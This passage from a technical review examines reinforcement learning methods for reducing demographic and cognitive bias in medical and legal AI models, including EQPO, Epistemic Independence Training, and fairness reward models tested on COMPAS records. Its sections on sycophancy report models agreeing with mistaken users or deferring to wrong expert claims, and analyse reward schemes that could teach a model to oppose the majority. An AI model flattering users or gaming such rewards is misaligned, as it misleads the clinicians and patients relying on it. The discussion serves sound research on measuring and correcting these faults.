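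The claim that EQPO narrowed MedGemma's detection gap by 23.8% has a similar problem. That figure compares EQPO with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning method, but ordinary GRPO had a slightly smaller gap than EQPO.

### Which patients gained and lost

For MedGemma-4B, Dai and colleagues also report F1 scores for each age band and sex in six of the data sets. EQPO did better than GRPO in 25 of the 33 groups, the same in one and worse in seven. It raised every group's chest X-ray scores by more than 20%. In one data set, the score for skin lesions in patients over 75 rose from 0.469 to 0.595. A model would score about 0.469 by calling every lesion benign, so the model had apparently begun to detect some of these patients' cancers.

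Results were worse for younger patients. Scores for the 18-to-25 group improved in only one of the six data sets. In HAM10000, another collection of skin lesions, scores fell by 21% for that group and by 29% for patients aged 26 to 50, but rose by 39% for patients aged 51 to 75. On mammograms, the score for the oldest patients fell by 14%. Dai and colleagues describe the losses among younger patients as minimal, which does not fit the HAM10000 results.

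Some of these changes may be due to chance. The test sets include 225 chest X-rays and 96 ultrasound recordings, which the researchers divide by age or sex. The ultrasounds come from about 16 people, at six recordings each, yet they count as much towards the overall averages as 6,625 images of skin lesions. The parity gap is especially unreliable, because when a model makes only a few positive diagnoses in a group, one mistake changes the rate a lot. Taking the difference between the best and worst groups also tends to exaggerate gaps, since random errors raise some groups' scores and lower others'.

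Each method has a single reported figure with no margin of error, so a difference as small as 6.48 against 6.66 means very little. The narrower F1 gap is the most convincing benefit because it appeared on all three models. However, average F1 scores were only between about 0.25 and 0.35, so the models were still poor at many of the diagnoses and would need to be much better before their more equal performance was useful to a hospital.

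### Training without group labels

Medical records often lack the labels that group weighting requires. EQPO-ND, Dai and colleagues' label-free version of EQPO, lists the rewards for the model's ten answers for each patient and clusters patients with similar lists. The idea is that patients whose cases are similarly difficult for the model need similar help, whatever their recorded identity.

The clusters partly matched real groups. In HAM10000 and the mammograms, the method separated a cluster of mainly elderly patients from the majority without being given patients' ages. But the weights were extreme. In HAM10000, the scaling factor averaged 2.113 for the elderly cluster and 0.001 for the majority, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. One likely reason is that the method uses rewards twice, first to form a low-scoring cluster and then to raise that cluster's weight because its scores are low.

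Comparing lists of rewards is also a crude way to measure difficulty, because the ten answers come in no meaningful order. Suppose the model gives one correct answer for each of two patients, but it is the first answer for one patient and the last for the other. The two cases are equally difficult, yet the usual distance measure would place them further apart than a patient with one correct answer and a patient with none. Sorting each patient's rewards before comparing them would avoid this. Dai and colleagues warn that clusters may reflect the scanner or the hospital instead of a demographic group.

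The effect of EQPO without labels depended on the model. On QoQ-Med3-8B, it had a detection gap of 5.70 points, close to the result with labels and well below GRPO's 10.38. Clustering patients at random gave 6.33, so most of that improvement did not depend on finding the right groups. On MedGemma-4B, the detection gap grew from 6.48 points under GRPO to 11.56 under EQPO without labels. The F1 gap grew too, although average F1 rose. A hospital without demographic labels could not measure this harm, because it would not know which group each patient belonged to.

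Panaganti and colleagues also avoid labels. They sort maths problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them, then use a form of Group DRO to give more weight to the bins with the highest average loss. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to GRPO. They tested no demographic groups. A difficulty bin could contain the hardest cases from every group, so better results on that bin may not narrow the gap between any two groups. The eight-attempt measure also overstates performance for medical use, where a doctor normally sees one answer.

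### When extra weight has nothing to act on

Giving a patient group more weight does not help the model learn from a prompt if all its answers to that prompt are wrong, because the advantages are zero at any weight. EQPO can only amplify what the model learns from other patients in the same group. For example, giving young women more weight will not teach the model to recognise a certain cancer in them unless it sometimes gets such a case right.

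Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of weight in *Multi-Task GRPO*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle and continually raised the weight of whichever kind the model did worst on. Pattern puzzles received an average weight of about 80% but made up only about 45% of the training batch after prompts that gave no training signal dropped out. The model's accuracy on its worst puzzle type rose from 30.3% to 41.9%, while its average accuracy across the three types fell from 52.0% to 43.9%.

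Their remedy is to keep drawing prompts until each type has its intended share of prompts that produce a signal. With equal weights, this sampler reached 54.6% on the worst type and 68.9% on average. Adding adaptive weights raised the result on the worst type to 58.8%. The sampler could be useful with patients, but a data set such as the ultrasounds, with 266 training recordings, might run out of informative cases. It also replaces cases that produce no signal with easier ones from the same group, so the model still wouldn't learn to recognise the cancer it always misses.

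Ramesh and colleagues found another problem that affects Group DRO. The GRPO loss can be zero both when the model gets everything right and when it gets everything wrong, so an algorithm that looks for the group with the highest loss may overlook a group for which every answer is wrong. They avoid this by using the average reward to find the weakest group. If Dai and colleagues' version of Group DRO relied on the GRPO loss, it was a weaker baseline than Group DRO could be.

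### From scans to written advice

In its main experiments, EQPO rewarded only the final diagnosis, not the reasoning or any treatment advice. So if the model uses a stereotype to reach a correct diagnosis for a patient from a small group, EQPO reinforces that stereotype more strongly than GRPO would.

The method could apply directly to written cases with a known answer. For the 49-year-old woman with chest tightness, developers could reward a recommendation to repeat the troponin test, and give cases about women more weight if the training set contained few of them. But a model could become equally accurate for men and women overall and still change its answer in some cases when only the patient's sex changed.

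Open-ended advice needs a different source of rewards. Dai and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 and added this score to the usual reward for a correct diagnosis. After 50 training steps on QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO beat resampling on 10 of 11 measures, and its detection gap was 6.0 points, compared with 7.6 for resampling. This shows that the weighting still works when the reward includes a score for reasoning, but not that it makes advice fairer, because the task was still diagnosis from images and any bias in Gemini's ratings would enter the reward.

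Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the fairness requirement in the reward model instead. Let $q_a$ be the average probability that the reward model assigns to the human raters' actual choices in cases about group $a$, and $q_b$ the same for group $b$. The simplest version of the method requires

$$|q_a-q_b|\leq\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a small tolerance. Training raises a penalty whenever the gap exceeds it. Developers can then use the reward model with GRPO, so the method could apply to advice that has no single correct answer. It still needs group labels, or a model that infers them from the text, and its guarantees weaken when the smallest group has few examples.

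On US census data about employment, this requirement cut the gap it targets from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, fairer rewards produce a fairer model. But the requirement concerns how well the reward model agrees with the raters. If raters consistently preferred dismissive answers to women with chest pain and thorough answers to men, a reward model could predict their preferences equally well for both groups, satisfying the requirement while passing on the bias.

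### Why past sentences make a poor target

Legal researchers already use reinforcement learning to predict sentences. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) trains a model with GRPO on a sample drawn from 82,138 past Chinese cases. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, reward a model for citing the right statutes, naming the right charge and predicting a sentence close to the one the court imposed. If the court's sentence was $S$ and the model predicts $\hat S$, that last part of the reward is

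$$e^{-\xi|\hat S-S|/S}$$

where $\xi$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Another part favours sentences that are typical for the charge in past cases.

Neither system weights defendants by group, and adding such weights could make bias worse. Suppose courts gave urban defendants 24 months for an offence and rural defendants 30 months for the same conduct. With $\xi=1$, a model that recommended 24 months for everyone would earn the full reward of 1 for urban defendants but 0.82 for rural ones. A developer might see rural defendants as the under-served group and raise their weight. Training would then push the model harder towards 30 months for them, and the gap in error rates between the two groups would shrink as the model learned to copy the courts' unequal treatment.

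Medicine has the same problem when recorded diagnoses reflect how doctors treated a group, for example when they missed heart attacks in women because they tested them too rarely. A biopsy-confirmed diagnosis of skin cancer is a safer training target because the laboratory result does not depend on the model's or the doctor's first impression, although doctors still decide whom to biopsy. In criminal sentencing, the court's decision is usually the only record, so a developer would first have to decide what the sentence should have been.

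## Rewarding models for ignoring irrelevant cues

A model that diagnoses panic because the note includes "the senior cardiologist thinks this is panic" is showing a cognitive bias. This bias can harm patients from any group, so giving some patients more weight in training does little to reduce it. Developers can reduce it with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning from human ratings is also one of its causes.

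### How ratings teach deference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training on human ratings makes a model agree with users who are wrong. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 40% of its answers, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With $\beta=1$, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.67 to 1.81, so the model agrees 64% of the time. A larger $\beta$ would raise that share further.

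The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

Raters may prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this, but if it is true, a doctor who already suspects panic would be a poor judge of answers to her own question. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. This requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false, and they have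 not tested it in training.

Models can learn to defer to experts and majorities in the same way if raters treat a claim that experts or most people support an answer as a sign that it is right. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a medical test in which three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters received the same wrong hint attributed to people of different rank. Accuracy fell most when the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician. The effect of attribution varies among larger models. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), attributing a suggestion to an expert raised DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy score from 0.04 to 0.27, while GPT-5.2's stayed at or below 0.05.

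### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

One remedy is to correct the ratings before the chatbot learns from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the usual formula for a rater's choice between two answers and add a term for the rater's reliability, also written $\beta$:

$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_1-r_2)}}$$

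Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every comparison. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance that a rater prefers an answer that scores two points higher from 88% to 55%, so the choice is weak evidence of which answer is better. When the two scores start out equal, a comparison with $\beta=0.1$ changes the reward model a tenth as much as one with $\beta=1$.

Horter and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each comparison. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The reliability is then

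$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold for suspicion and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a choice with $D=0.2$ gets a weight of 0.95 and one with $D=0.9$ gets 0.02.

The judge assesses both the situation and the answer the rater chose. A note that mentions anxiety might lead raters to favour a diagnosis of panic. If a rater still prefers the answer that orders a second troponin test, that rating is the kind a developer most wants to keep, and it retains almost full weight.

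The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They simulated poor raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% afterwards. When trained with a fixed $\beta$, it learned the raters' bias and chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time.

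This simulation favors the method because every comparison paired a correct answer with a biased one, so identifying the biased answer also revealed which one the rater should have preferred. Real raters often compare two answers that are each partly right. The benefit also depended heavily on how reliably the judge identified the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

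Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. In medicine, the model might also misclassify expertise as bias. For example, a rater may prefer the answer that follows the cardiologist's opinion because the rater knows the cardiologist is right.

### A majority that is right half the time

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the model directly for resisting a cue, without using raters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. The paper's conference version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, describes the aim as teaching models that cues are unreliable, so that the models neither follow nor reject them.

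The researchers took 4,637 exam questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry and reduced each to two options. They then added a made-up claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim favored the right answer in half the questions and the wrong answer in the other half, so it gave no clue to the right answer. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers used GRPO to adjust the model according to the rewards those answers received.

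An answer in the required format earns 0.1, and a correct one earns another 1.0. A further reward depends on the majority claim. If the claim is wrong, the model gains a robustness bonus of 0.5 for answering correctly and loses 0.5 for following the majority. If the claim is right, the model gets nothing extra for agreeing but pays a contrarian penalty of 0.3 for answering wrongly. The totals for a properly formatted answer are:

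| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority supports the right answer | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Majority supports the wrong answer | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The balance between right and wrong claims in the training data matters. A model trained only on wrong claims learned to go against the majority. It kept its original answer 84.2% of the time when the claim was wrong, up from 63.6%, but only 71.2% of the time when the claim was right, down from 90.4%.

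### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 432 questions in subjects it had not trained on, including health. They compared EIT with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of correct reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Cue in the question | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
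| Majority supports the right answer | 83.8 | 85.2 | 91.9 |
| Majority supports the wrong answer | 70.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Expert supports the right answer | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Expert supports the wrong answer | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Irrelevant detail favours the right answer | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Irrelevant detail favours the wrong answer | 45.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Right answer listed first | 93.2 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
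| Right answer listed second | 47.7 | 75.0 | 40.9 |

Training raised accuracy with a misleading majority from 70.1% to 83.3%. More than half of that gain came from better answers in general, since accuracy without any cue also rose by 7.4 points. The misleading claim lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 6.9 points and the trained model's by only 1.1. Size alone did not give larger models the same protection, as the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 75.2% with a misleading majority.

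Resistance to false expert claims, which were not in the training data, improved much less, from 73.1% to 75.6%. The largest apparent transfer was to irrelevant details, where accuracy rose by 39.1 points, but this figure is doubtful. The untrained model's two accuracy scores on this test, 78.8% and 45.9%, are also its scores on a validation set with different questions, which suggests a copying error. The added details were also remarks such as a person's liking for Italian cooking, which don't obviously favour either answer.

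Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than EIT when an irrelevant detail favoured the right answer, and much higher when the right answer came second. Its scores for the two positions are identical in every test, so the researchers may have pooled them. Even if they did, its score of 75.0% is higher than EIT's average of 65.7% across both positions. EIT therefore did not fix the preference for the first option, and it may not fix the order effects seen in the Polish criminal cases either. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues address option order directly by training a model to give consistent answers when the options are reordered.

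Fine-tuning was less reliable on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy without cues fell from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to chance. Fine-tuning also taught models to sound independent, often without checking their reasoning. In 50 sampled answers, 89% contained a phrase about thinking independently, but only 12% contained a check of the reasoning. With EIT, 72% contained such a phrase and 91% contained a check. If a doctor reads "I should not let authority influence my judgment" in a model's reasoning, that phrase is weak evidence that the model checked its reasoning.

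Training models to imitate balanced examples can still reduce some cognitive biases. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that credit an option with more good features once they have chosen it, as a model might do with its first diagnosis. They fine-tuned models on 2,500 examples in which a feature gets the same assessment whether or not the model chose the option. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between the good features credited to chosen and rejected options went from 0.32 to −0.07, which slightly favors the rejected options.

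EIT training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions not used in training, from 70.0% to 75.5% when the cue was a misleading majority and from 41.5% to 50.5% when it was a false expert claim. With the false expert claim, the trained model still got about half the questions wrong, and its accuracy was 26 points lower than without a cue. In a hospital, a wrong opinion from a senior colleague is also a more likely cue than a poll.

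### Why opposing the majority can pay

Wang and colleagues write that their rewards make ignoring the cue the best strategy, but a model that has no idea which of two answers is right earns more by opposing the majority. Their claim would hold if only accuracy were rewarded, because the majority is right half the time. With the extra rewards, a model that always follows the majority earns 1.1 half the time and −0.4 half the time, for an average of 0.35. A model that always opposes the majority earns 1.6 half the time and −0.2 half the time, for an average of 0.70. Guessing without regard to the majority earns an average of 0.525.

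Write $\gamma_1$ for the robustness bonus, which is the same size as the penalty for following a wrong majority, and $\gamma_2$ for the contrarian penalty. The advantage of opposing over following is

$$\frac{(1+\gamma_1)-\gamma_2}{2}-\frac{1-\gamma_1}{2}=\gamma_1-\frac{\gamma_2}{2}$$

The incentive to oppose the cue disappears only if the contrarian penalty is twice the robustness bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, the penalty would have to be 1.0, but the researchers set it at 0.3 because they considered resisting a wrong cue more important.

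The trained model mostly doesn't show this tilt. If it had learned to oppose the majority, it would be less accurate when the majority is right than when the majority is wrong. Instead, it was 8.6 points more accurate, down from 13.7 before training. For expert claims, this difference grew from 9.4 to 12.3 points, so by this measure the model relied on experts slightly more than before. The model did show a tilt against irrelevant details, scoring 7.5 points better when they favoured the wrong answer. This evidence is weak, however, because on the validation set it scored 7.8 points worse when they did.

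One reason may be that the tilt earns more reward only when the model is unsure, and Qwen3-4B could answer most of the questions. The model also began with a habit of following the majority, which training may have weakened without reversing. With only two possible rewards per prompt, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel the difference between a large incentive and a small one. The published formula for EIT leaves this division out, so the incentive should remain. A developer who uses these rewards for a harder medical task, where the model is often unsure, should check for a tilt towards contradicting the doctor.

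### The same advice for a different patient

A patient's identity can also be an irrelevant cue. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) trained medical models to give the same advice whatever the patient's race or sex.

They started with about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's identity. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answered each one. Gemini then added a randomly selected race, ethnicity or gender to the question, and the model in training answered this version twice. A separate program measured how close in meaning each answer was to the teacher's, and the closer one became the preferred answer, $y_w$. The other became the rejected answer, $y_l$. The researchers then trained the model to minimise

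$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{b}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w)-\frac{b}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l)-m\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length. The constant $b$ is a scale and $m$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Dividing by length stops the model from gaining merely by favouring shorter answers.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two medical models, Meditron and OpenBioLLM, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between groups on 6 of 10 questions, and by 35 points on one. Training narrowed the gaps in pain treatment, referrals and scans for all four models. In a set of triage cases, significant differences between groups disappeared. Accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions did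 not decline substantially.

The method rewards answers close to the teacher's, which measures fairness only indirectly, because a different answer may be equally fair or the teacher's may be wrong. A question that omits the patient's sex may not be neutral either, because the teacher may treat a cardiology patient as male by default, as the models that Tsintsiper and colleagues tested did. Training would then teach the model to treat women as it treats men, which is right for a second troponin test but wrong wherever sex is medically relevant. Poulain and colleagues therefore tell developers to screen out cases in which identity should change the answer.

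The preferred answers also come from a fixed set, so the model cannot learn from new answers it produces as it improves. *BiasGRPO* instead uses GRPO with a reward model trained specifically to recognise bias, which lets the language model keep trying new answers during training.

### When the consultant is right

The main objection to this approach is that an expert's opinion is often evidence. Unlike a patient's race, which is irrelevant to how much a broken leg hurts, a cardiologist's interpretation of an electrocardiogram gives a doctor a good deal of information. A model that ignored it would make more mistakes.

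In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 308 clinical questions to test how models respond to right and wrong answers from specialists and medical students. When a specialist gave the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 8.8. When a medical student gave the same right answer, their accuracy fell by 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. But GPT-4o adopted a specialist's wrong answer 16.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a student's.

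Explanations influenced the answers more than the clinician's rank did. When a clinician gave a sound explanation, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its initial errors, even without being told the clinician's rank. When the researchers supplied a plausible but false explanation, the model abandoned 31.2% of its correct answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making models harder to persuade is not the solution.

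How much an opinion should count depends on how reliable its source is. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses. The model is right with probability $q$, the consultant is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the consultant is right is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

With $q=0.7$ and $p=0.9$, this probability is about 79%, so the model should change its answer. With $p=0.5$, it is 30%, the same as the chance that the model was wrong before it saw the opinion, so the opinion adds nothing. EIT trains a model with $p$ fixed at 0.5, which teaches it to ignore opinions. That is right for an invented poll, but a consultant is probably right more than half the time on such questions, so their opinion is useful evidence.

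To test whether EIT made Qwen3-4B too likely to reject expert claims, Wang and colleagues added expert claims that were always right. Accuracy with these claims rose from 84.7% to 89.3% after training, so the model had not learned to reject experts. They take this as a sign that the model checks claims before accepting them. It could also mean that the model relies more on expert claims, as the wider gap in accuracy between right and wrong claims suggests.

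Other ways of reducing deference seem to make models ignore good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. Half the suggestions corrected real mistakes. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the reliable sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 passed up many more justified corrections than Sonnet 5, though it would look much better in a test of sycophancy alone.

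When the researchers told models not to defer to users, the models also paid less attention to reliable sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). In two small open models, switching off 1,000 of the internal numbers that supported deference to users also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers did not test EIT, so reinforcement learning may still separate the two behaviours better than instructions can.

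In law, authority can be binding as well as informative. A trial judge generally has to follow a higher court's precedent even if she thinks it was wrongly decided, so a model that ignored the phrase "the Supreme Court has held" would give bad advice however well it reasoned. But a model should discount the cue in one of Wang and colleagues' examples. A landowner has a court-ordered right to cross a neighbour's land because his own has no road access, and then a new road opens. The untrained model's reasoning included the rule that such a right depends on necessity, but the model gave the wrong answer because "a study" supported it. The trained model applied the rule. If the prompt had cited a binding judgment instead of an unnamed study, the model would have been right to defer to it.

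A better training set would therefore include sources of different reliability and give the model some way to tell them apart. For example, specialists might be right in 90% of the training cases within their field and 60% outside it, while anonymous polls were right in 50%. Developers could then check whether the model gives each source about the right weight by using the approach in *BASIL* (2025), which compares the change in a model's stated probabilities with the change that Bayes' rule would require. For binding precedents, they would need to reward the model for recognising which court's decision governs the case.

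## Scoring the fairness of each reasoning step

Wang and colleagues trained a model to resist majority claims, but their method requires questions with known answers. Many medical and legal decisions, such as refusing bail or choosing surgery over medication, have no known right answer because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A reader can still check the reasoning behind such a decision and object to a step that infers something about a person from their group. Some researchers therefore score the reasoning as well as the answer.

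The grounds for a decision also matter in law. Under the US Constitution, a person who challenges a law as racially discriminatory must show that it has a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Duane Buck, a prisoner on death row in Texas, because his own lawyer had introduced evidence that his race made him more likely to be dangerous. The Court did not have to decide whether Buck was dangerous.

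Developers already reward models for sound reasoning steps, but neither of the two methods described here measures fairness. *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a medical model's work on whether it asks the right question, finds evidence, and appraises and applies it. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* adds a reward for identifying the factors that affect a sentence, such as the amount of money involved, because a model can predict the right sentence for the wrong reasons.

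### A weighted vote over 32 chains

Hall and colleagues presented the Fairness Reward Model, which scores the fairness of each reasoning step, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They had four Llama models write many chains of reasoning for each of 4,395 questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, which produced 255,000 steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these steps (21%) as biased and the rest as unbiased. The researchers then trained a small model with one billion parameters to predict these labels. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means fairer reasoning.

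To use the scorer on a new case, a language model first writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. Let $r_k$ be the average score of the steps in chain $k$. The weight of that chain's vote is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the fairness scores affect the weight of each chain. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in an ordinary majority vote, and a low one gives almost all the weight to the chains with the highest scores.

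One of the researchers' examples concerns a 21-year-old Black man with no prior charges who faces a felony charge. One chain treats his age, race and sex as neutral, points to his clean record and concludes that he is unlikely to reoffend. Its average score is 0.931. Another chain places him in a demographic group with higher reoffending rates and concludes that his risk is high. Its average is 0.699. With $\tau=0.2$ and only these two chains, the first has a weight of

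$$\frac{e^{0.931/0.2}}{e^{0.931/0.2}+e^{0.699/0.2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.16}}\approx0.76$$

and the second has a weight of 0.24. The fairer chain counts about 3.2 times as much, so in a vote of 32 chains with only these two scores, eight fair chains would outvote 24 biased ones. With $\tau=0.8$ it would take 14.

This method works after training and does not change the language model. It can only choose among answers the model has given, so if all 32 chains reach the same biased conclusion, weighting them makes no difference.

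### Results on the COMPAS records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software from a company then called Northpointe. It estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, partly from a questionnaire that most defendants answer on arrival in jail. How it works is a trade secret. A Wisconsin court used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016.

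That year the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the software. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did reoffend, the software had rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants.

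Researchers have since used these records to test other systems. Hall and colleagues gave language models each defendant's demographic details and criminal history and asked whether the risk was high or low, so their results apply to the language models, not the COMPAS software. The weighted vote reduced the gap in false-positive rates between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. For example, a gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to between 5 and 15.

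The researchers tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The scorer raised Mistral's accuracy by more than 10% and reduced the total of the two error-rate gaps, but it left a wider gap in true-positive rates than a plain majority vote did. Telling Llama to be fair narrowed some gaps but made it substantially less accurate. The scorer also narrowed gaps in two tasks very different from its training questions, moderating online comments and matching biographies to occupations.

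Having a model reason more would not have done the same. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models on COMPAS and two financial data sets. They found that switching on reasoning created more than five times as many race- or sex-dependent answers as it removed.

An error in ProPublica's data inflates the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error hardly affects the software's false-positive rates, so it probably doesn't explain the narrower gap in Hall and colleagues' results either.

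It is less certain that the improvement came from scoring steps separately. A scorer trained on whole reasoning chains, using GPT-4o-mini's labels, did about as well on COMPAS. The step-by-step scorer had a clear advantage only on the online comments. A scorer trained on whether each chain reached the correct BBQ answer widened the COMPAS gaps.

### What the scorer learned to notice

The scorer can be only as good as GPT-4o-mini's labels. Three of the researchers checked about 100 steps each and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 75% of them, compared with 88% agreement among themselves. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but most steps are unbiased, so two labellers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

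$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.61 between the researchers and 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and a researcher. For comparison, a program that called every step unbiased would have matched 79% of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

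In one recurring kind of disagreement, GPT-4o-mini marked a step as biased because it named a group, even when the step only repeated the question. In another, it passed steps in which the model had invented details that fitted a stereotype. The imbalance in the labels may add to the second problem. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that step scorers trained on very unbalanced data give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps.

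These faults appear in one of Hall and colleagues' examples, a young African American man with one prior charge who is accused of battery. Both chains include the statistic that African American defendants reoffend more often. The first then relies mainly on his short record and ends with a prediction of low risk. The second uses his demographic group as evidence against him and ends with a prediction of high risk. Their scores are 0.7443 and 0.7450, so the two votes have practically equal weight. The scorer penalised both chains for mentioning the statistic, but the scores barely reflect that only the second chain used it to judge his risk.

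In medicine, a scorer that reacts to group names might penalise the correct statement that many laboratories use a lower troponin threshold for women. It might also fail to flag the inference from "recent divorce" to "panic", because that inference names no protected group.

Another way to use step scores is to interrupt the model while it is still reasoning. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, add up the suspicion from each step and insert a reminder when the total gets too high. If step $t$ has a bias score of $b_t$, the running total is

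$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+b_t-k)$$

where $k$ is an allowance that lets small suspicions fade. With $k=0.2$, scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 give totals of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger a reminder after the third step.

The method's results depend on how it calculates $b_t$. One version measured how strongly the model preferred the stereotyped answer to "not enough information". This version raised accuracy for all six open models tested on BBQ questions without enough evidence, but lowered it for five of them on questions with enough evidence, because the evidence sometimes supports the stereotyped answer. In another version, a language model read each step and judged whether it relied on a stereotype or on stated evidence. With GPT-4o mini, this avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by reminders at fixed intervals.

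### Training a better detector

A scorer that could distinguish mentioning a stereotype from using one would avoid some of these mistakes. Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) trained *BiasGuard*, a model with 14 billion parameters, to do this. It detects bias in text written by other models and does not make decisions about people. In one example, a sentence reports the claim that being around Muslims is stressful and calls the claim ridiculous. A detector that matches words might flag the sentence, but BiasGuard generates reasoning that the writer is rejecting the stereotype and labels the sentence unbiased.

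The researchers trained BiasGuard in two stages. They wrote rules for recognising bias, based on work in sociology, and a larger model produced examples of reasoning that applied these rules. BiasGuard first learned to imitate the examples. It then wrote eight analyses of each text, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that reached the right verdict. This second stage raised accuracy on all five test sets, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

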